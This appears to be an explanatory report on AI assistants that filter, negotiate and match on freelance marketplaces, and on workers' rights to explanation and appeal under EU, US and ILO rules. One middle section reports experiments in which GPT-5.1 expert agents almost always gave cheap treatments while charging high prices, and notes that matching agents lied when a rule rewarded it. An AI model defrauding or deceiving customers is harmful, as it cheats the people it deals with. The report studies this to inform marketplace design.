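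Better models did accept fewer contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. In the example, a designer's assistant would make this mistake by accepting €290. Simple software can prevent it by checking every deal against the principal's limit before the assistant accepts.

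Instructions had mixed effects. In Project Deal, telling an assistant to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. In Liang and Xu's test, the patience that the instructions assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in the split that could be attributed to the experimental design. The two results may be compatible, because Liang and Xu's instructions told both sides how much each stood to lose from delay, which changes what is worth accepting, while aggression mostly changes how an assistant speaks. An assistant that reveals its client's urgent need for money could therefore weaken her bargaining position.

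### When one side knows what the job needs

A designer often knows better than the client whether a website needs a small repair or a complete rebuild. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested how GPT-5.1 agents behave in markets where sellers have this advantage. Four agents played experts who set prices, and four played customers who chose an expert or stayed out of the market. Half of the customers' problems were big. A cheap treatment fixed only small problems and an expensive one fixed both kinds, but customers could not tell which treatment they needed.

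In 600 single-round markets, experts with no particular goal planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price whenever the rules allowed it. Customers mostly stayed away when there were no rules against fraud. Making experts liable for solving the problem brought all the customers back, but the experts still overcharged them.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and customers returned, but fraud continued. The table shows results for the case with no liability and no way to recognize an expert from an earlier round. Profits are per round, in the experiment's units.

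| Instruction to the experts | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Expert's average profit | Customer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular goal | 99.8% | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| Maximize your own payoff | 100% | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Care only about fairness between the two of you | 1.7% | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| Maximize the combined payoff | 6.4% | −0.82 | 6.23 |

The instruction to care about both sides nearly eliminated this kind of fraud but left the experts with no profit, so an assistant with that instruction would be a poor advocate for a freelancer. People playing the same game under-treated 73% of big problems, less often than the default agents but much more often than the agents with social goals.

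Letting customers recognize experts raised customers' earnings when experts had no particular goal, but sharply lowered them when experts were told to maximize their own payoff, because customers kept returning to experts who had cheated them. Liability therefore looks more dependable than ratings for this problem. A marketplace could hold the client's payment in escrow until the site works.

The agents were playing a game with neutral labels such as "Player A," and GPT-5.1 might behave better toward a real customer. Still, the result is a reason to test assistants rather than rely only on their developers' published goals.

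### Loyal assistants under a neutral rule

Assistants can be fully loyal to their own principals while the platform applies a neutral rule to the information they submit. *Deferred acceptance*, a matching method from 1962, works like this when workers apply to clients:

1. Each worker's assistant ranks the clients, and each client's assistant ranks the workers.
2. Every worker applies to her first choice.
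3. Each client provisionally keeps the best applicant and rejects the others.
4. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and clients may replace the worker they were keeping.
5. The process stops when nobody has another application to make.

If the rankings are truthful, the result is *stable*, meaning that no worker and client would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Workers cannot gain by misstating their rankings. Shahidi and colleagues note that platforms such as Upwork use simpler recommendations because few people could rank thousands of options. An AI agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its principal wants.

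*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared deferred acceptance with free negotiation. Five agents represented applicants, and five represented the companies or schools they were applying to. The agents used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each combination of settings ran 100 times. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation in randomly assigned pairs did so in at most 60%. Negotiation worked better when applicants chose whom to talk to, and in a few settings it produced stable matches almost every time.

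The agents also ranked their options more truthfully than people did. In comparable settings under deferred acceptance, they submitted truthful rankings 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment. They lied much more under a rule that rewarded lying, and often gained by it, so their truthfulness depends on the rule as well as the model. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools, so the method may not work as well in hiring.

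Even this neutral rule favors the side that goes first. Suppose Ines prefers client X and Jan prefers client Y, but X prefers Jan and Y prefers Ines. If the workers apply to the clients, both workers get their first choice and both clients get their second. If the clients make the offers, the reverse happens. Both results are stable, so the platform has to decide which side goes first.

This form of deferred acceptance also leaves out the pay rate, and it needs many jobs and workers at the same time. A freelance platform could run it once a day for similar jobs with fixed rates, but clients who needed someone within the hour would have to hire another way.

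### What changes when an assistant replaces a list

Clients who search a list themselves make most of the judgments. An assistant makes some of those judgments for them when it filters, communicates and bargains, and each of these tasks puts different values at stake.

Filtering makes loyalty and fair exposure harder to reconcile. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) observes that users often can't see an agent's most important decisions, such as which options it excludes and how it resolves conflicts between their requirements. A client who wants a fast, cheap designer can weigh speed against price herself when she reads a list, but an assistant may drop every slower designer before she sees a name. An assistant loyal to its client owes those designers little beyond honesty and equal treatment regardless of race or sex, so the platform has to protect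 their chances in the search that supplies the names. The platform is also better placed to give newcomers trials, which a single client has little reason to offer.

Honesty and confidentiality become central when an assistant speaks with workers, because it can learn things that a list of what they have chosen to publish would not show, such as that a worker has no other work or would accept €300. Workers therefore need to know whom the assistant is working for before they answer. They also need time to answer, because the agents in the simulation by Bansal and colleagues gave a large advantage to whoever replied first.

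Bargaining makes pay depend on how well a worker is represented. If a designer lists a fixed rate of €400, a client who would pay €500 pays €400 like everyone else, and one who can pay only €350 looks elsewhere. If the rate were negotiable, an assistant could arrange a deal at €325 with the second client, which would benefit both sides, but it could also push the designer down to €300 with the first. If the assistant guesses her minimum from her past rates, it may also perpetuate an existing pay gap between women and men.

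The evidence best supports giving clients and workers separate assistants, each loyal to its own side, along with a neutral matching rule and minimum protections for both. There is little reason to trust one assistant with both parties' negotiating limits. Since many workers will have a weak assistant or none, platforms could also let workers mark a listed rate as final. A client's assistant could still decline that rate, but it could not ask the worker to lower it.

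## Explanation, human review and appeal

Minimum protections help a worker only if she can find out when someone has broken them. A client's assistant may reject her because of a wrong date on her profile or a bias against her name, and she cannot challenge the decision if she never hears about it.

*Procedural fairness* concerns how someone reaches a decision, whatever the result. On a labor marketplace, it has five parts:

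- *Notice.* The worker learns that software will judge her and, later, that it has done so.
- *Reasons.* She learns what counted for or against her.
- *Correction.* She can fix wrong information.
- *Human review.* A person with the power to change the decision looks at it again.
- *Appeal.* She can take the dispute to someone who did not make the decision.

Good results alone may not satisfy people. He et al. cite research in which job applicants considered hiring by algorithm less fair even when the outcome favored them.

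### Decisions that workers never see

A designer may never learn that an AI assistant left her off a shortlist, whereas a driver who loses her account finds out when she next opens the app.

Suppose a platform returns the same 40 equally good designers in each of 20 searches in a month, and each client's assistant forwards three names to the client. Dana, one of the 40, can expect to be forwarded 1.5 times on average. Even if every assistant picks at random, she has a 21% chance of never being forwarded, so a month without invitations is very little evidence of a problem. After 60 searches that chance would be below 1%, so never being forwarded would be good evidence of a problem, but Dana doesn't know how many searches she appeared in.

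Workers can challenge the decisions they see. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names. A similar figure for shortlists would be hard to collect, because the people an assistant wrongly rejects rarely know about the rejection.

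### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. Some of its rights are only for employees, but its rules on automated systems that process personal data also protect the self-employed. The duties fall on the platform, wherever it is based, if the work takes place in the EU. The platform must:

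- tell people before a selection begins which automated systems it will use, which main factors they consider and how much each factor matters;
- explain any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and provide a contact person who can discuss it;
- give written reasons for suspending an account or refusing payment, and have a person make any decision to suspend;
- answer a request for review within two weeks;
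- let workers take their ratings and reviews to another service.

The directive also forbids platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state, even during selection. A platform's AI interviewer therefore could not score how enthusiastic a designer sounds. Platforms cannot use these systems to infer race or ethnic origin either, so an audit for discrimination may depend on workers volunteering that information.

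According to the European Union's introduction to the directive, these rules cover a freelance marketplace only if it plays a significant role in matching clients with workers. A site that only advertises or lists service providers doesn't count. Upwork probably qualifies, because it ranks workers, invites them through its own assistant and handles their pay. The case for covering a platform gets stronger as its assistant does more of the matching.

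The directive probably does not cover the developer of an outside assistant, because it applies to work under a contract between the worker and the platform or an intermediary, and the developer normally has no contract with the worker. A marketplace that left all the choosing to outside assistants might therefore avoid some duties, although its own search results would still affect who gets work.

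According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the right to human review does not cover "business users," who in EU law are people who sell to consumers through an online marketplace. A designer who makes websites for companies may therefore have a stronger right to review than one who makes them for families.

Countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put parts of the directive in place. Germany and Denmark had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

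If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a freelancer generally cannot rely on the directive in a case against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine the country, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a different directive, but the fine does not get the freelancer an explanation.

### Data protection and the Uber cases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies in every member state and protects people whatever their employment status. Under it, companies may not let an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life (summarized in Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can usually still ask for human review. They can also request their data and an explanation of how the system works.

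Whoever decides why and how to use the data must comply. That is the platform for a ranking and probably the client for an outside assistant, unless she is hiring for purely personal or household reasons.

Drivers have used these rights with some success. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using software to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The software acted on suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber said it would appeal. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a report carried by Euronext.

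The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The drivers waited six years for a decision, and the fine goes to the state.

In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to explain to other drivers why it had deactivated their accounts. The court found that human involvement in most of those decisions was little more than symbolic.

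A shortlist is harder to challenge than a closed account because a person makes the final choice. But in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a shortlist could be an automated decision about everyone it leaves out. A worker would still have to show that the decision affected her significantly, which is easier if the job was a $20,000 contract than a $200 logo.

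### Ranking disclosure and the AI Act

A 2019 EU regulation requires online marketplaces to publish the main factors in their rankings, including any effect of payment. Marketplaces must also give reasons when they suspend a seller, and larger ones must have a complaints process. The regulation applies to people who sell to consumers, so it offers little protection to a designer whose clients are all businesses. The European Commission proposed repealing most of it in November 2025.

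The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, in a category that includes access to self-employment. Developers of these systems must assess and document the risks and make human oversight possible. Platforms and business clients that use the systems must tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them. If a decision significantly affects someone, they must also explain the AI's role to that person on request.

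These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027. They will not apply to someone who uses an assistant to hire a decorator for her own home. A right to an explanation also does not require anyone to reconsider the decision.

### US law and the case against Workday

US employment law mainly protects employees and applicants for employee jobs. A freelancer who faces racial discrimination can sue under an 1866 civil rights law that covers contracts, but she has to prove that the discrimination was intentional, and showing that a neutral filter has unequal effects is not enough.

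*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be liable for employment discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its screening software rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his main claims proceed, accepting that Workday could be the employers' *agent* in the legal sense if they had delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. A supplier of a simple spreadsheet would not be liable on this basis.

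In 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

On this reasoning, the developer of an assistant that rejects applicants could be liable along with the client. But the federal laws in the case normally exclude independent contractors and cover only employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination. Many clients on freelance marketplaces have fewer employees than that.

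State and city rules add other duties.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Independent contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Notify candidates and publish a yearly bias audit | Not clearly covered |
| Illinois, since January 2026 | Employers | Give notice of AI use and avoid discriminatory effects | Mostly outside |
| California civil rights rules, since October 2025 | Employers and their agents, which can include software suppliers | Avoid discriminatory systems and keep records for four years | Mostly outside |
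| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Larger businesses | Give notice and explanations, and often a way to opt out or appeal | Covered |
| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | Developers and businesses that use AI | Give notice and reasons, and allow correction and appeal | Unclear |

California's privacy rules are the most useful for freelancers because they explicitly cover independent contracting opportunities. They apply only when software replaces or nearly replaces human judgment, so a platform could argue that they don't cover a shortlist from which a client chooses. Colorado's law came closest to full procedural fairness, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

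### A global standard for platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted a treaty on platform work in June 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the vote was 406 to 8, and the United States voted against the treaty while the United Kingdom abstained.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platforms that use automated decision-making to organize or "facilitate" work, so it is easier to apply to a freelance marketplace than the EU directive is. It includes self-employed workers, although countries can exclude limited categories. Before engaging workers, platforms must tell them about automated systems. On request, platforms must also explain in writing significant decisions that harm a worker's access to work.

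The right to a review is narrower and covers unpaid money, suspensions, deactivations and the end of a worker's engagement. A designer left off a shortlist could therefore get reasons but have no right to a review. The duties apply to platforms, so they do not directly bind clients or the developers of outside assistants.

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, in June 2027 at the earliest. The employment law firm Littler reports that negotiators strongly disagreed about the rules on automated decisions, partly because some thought the ILO should regulate labor rather than technology.

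### Whether these duties work

New York City's audit law has one of the longest track records, and its results have been poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software influences hiring enough to need an audit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

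The city has not enforced the law well either. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

Better enforcement would not help workers whom an assistant never contacts, because the law protects only people who have applied for a particular job. An audit would not correct a mistake about one person either, because it compares groups.

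Voluntary standards have had mixed results. Fairwork (2025) rated 16 online work platforms on a ten-point scale and separately assessed whether decisions affecting workers followed a fair process. To pass, a platform needed an appeals process and a way to reach a human representative.

| Platform | Score out of 10 | Met the test for a fair process |
|---|---|---|
| ComeUp, Elharefa, Translated | 8 | Yes |
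| Creative Words, Terawork | 7 | Yes |
| Prolific | 5 | No |
| SoyFreelancer | 4 | Yes |
| Appen | 3 | No |
| Fiverr | 2 | Yes |
| Remotasks | 2 | No |
| PeoplePerHour | 1 | Yes |
| Clickworker, Upwork | 1 | No |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, Freelancer, Microworkers | 0 | No |

A missing point means Fairwork found too little evidence to award it, not that it proved the platform had failed. This matters most for platforms that did not cooperate, since Fairwork had to rely on public documents and workers' answers to score them.

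Workers may also be unable to use an appeals process because they don't know it exists. In a Fairwork survey of 776 workers, 40% did not know about appeals processes. The sample does not represent all online workers, but respondents had worked on a platform for at least a month, so they should be more likely than newcomers to know how to appeal.

Some platforms made changes in response to Fairwork's ratings. They made 56 after the previous report in 2023, compared with 17 in the period before it. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, raised its score from 1 to 8 by adding promises to its terms, including an appeals process and regular audits of its matching software. Fairwork warns that it still has to check whether workers benefit in practice.

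Workers seem to do best when they can point to a specific rule or a closed account. Besides the Uber cases, Italian unions won their case against Deliveroo's booking system, and Manjang got his Uber Eats account back in a settlement. No worker in these cases first had to find out that an AI assistant had considered and rejected them.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Platforms may object that workers will game any factor they learn about. If an assistant favors replies within an hour, workers who can afford their own assistants will reply in seconds. If it searches for certain keywords, everyone will add them.

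The risk of manipulation is a good reason not to publish every detail of how a marketplace ranks workers, but a weaker reason to hide a worker's own data from her. The EU's ranking regulation lets marketplaces withhold details that would make manipulation easy. If a designer learns that her profile seems to show no recent work, she can add real projects for the platform to check. A factor that people can satisfy without being better at the job may also be a poor one to use.

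An assistant's supplier can usually explain a decision without revealing trade secrets such as its formula. For example, it could tell a designer that she would have made the shortlist with one project in the past six months. A competitor could learn more by collecting thousands of such answers, much as the Malt researchers worked out Gemini's weights. Limiting how many explanations each account can request would make this harder.

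The ILO treaty requires countries to protect commercially sensitive information. But under EU data protection law, a company can no longer refuse an explanation just by citing secrecy. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see.

The most serious objection to human review for small clients is the time it takes. Suppose 40 designers apply for a job and an assistant forwards three to the client. If she spent 15 minutes reviewing each of the other 37, she would need more than nine hours, and the assistant would have saved her no time.

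Sending automatically generated reasons costs almost nothing. A person could then review only the cases in which a worker identifies a likely mistake. If four of the 37 workers do, the reviews take an hour, which is reasonable for a large contract but still too much for a $50 errand. For small jobs, the platform could handle the reviews and pay for them from its fees.

Under-resourced human review can become a formality, as the Amsterdam court found at Uber. The EU directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to employ enough trained people to oversee automated decisions, let them override those decisions, and protect them from punishment for doing so.

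### An appeal by a worker whom an outside assistant passed over

Suppose Dana lives in Milan, where the directive's rules are in force. A dog-grooming company in Turin posts a €1,000 website job on a freelance marketplace, and Dana applies. The company uses its own assistant to collect the 40 applications through the platform's server. The assistant drops everyone who has not finished a project on the platform in the past six months, then picks the best three from the rest.

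Dana has completed no work there for eight months because she spent five on parental leave and three working for a client elsewhere. The company hires someone the same afternoon, and Dana notices the next day that the job is filled.

1. *She asks the platform for an explanation.* If the platform counts as a digital labor platform under the directive, it must explain its own part. It replies that it ranked her twelfth and sent her application to the assistant. It has no record of the six-month filter.
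2. *She tries to ask the client.* She has no contact details, and under rules like Upwork's she may not contact the client outside the platform. The platform agrees to forward her request.
3. *The client asks her assistant for the reason.* Under data protection law, she normally has a month to reply to Dana. If the assistant kept a log, it can report the filter. If not, its answer may be a plausible guess.
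4. *A person tests the reason.* The client runs the selection again with Dana's outside project added and everything else unchanged. Dana now makes the top three, so the gap probably decided the result. Several runs would make this more certain, since a model's choices can vary.
5. *They look for a remedy.* The job has gone to someone who did nothing wrong. With a one-in-three chance of a €1,000 job, Dana lost about €333 in expected pay, before costs and fees.

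Dana might have a discrimination claim, because EU equality law covers access to self-employment and a filter on gaps may burden women more than men. She would need evidence about other applicants, which the client and the platform hold. A lawsuit would probably cost her far more than €333. She also could not easily hold the assistant's developer responsible, because the client chose to use the assistant and she has no contract with the developer.

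The platform could make the appeal much quicker by requiring every assistant that uses its server to keep a log and return a short reason for each applicant it drops. Dana would get a message within minutes saying that the assistant had found no recent projects. She could add the missing project while the job was still open, and the assistant could reconsider her before the client made an offer.

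Designers who had not applied would get too many messages if the platform reported every search. It could instead send them a monthly summary with the number of searches they appeared in, the number of shortlists they reached and the most common reasons for rejection. If Dana's summary showed that assistants had dropped her for the same gap in her work history in 18 of 20 searches, she could ask the platform for one review of how it presents that history. One correction could help her with many clients, including those she can't identify.
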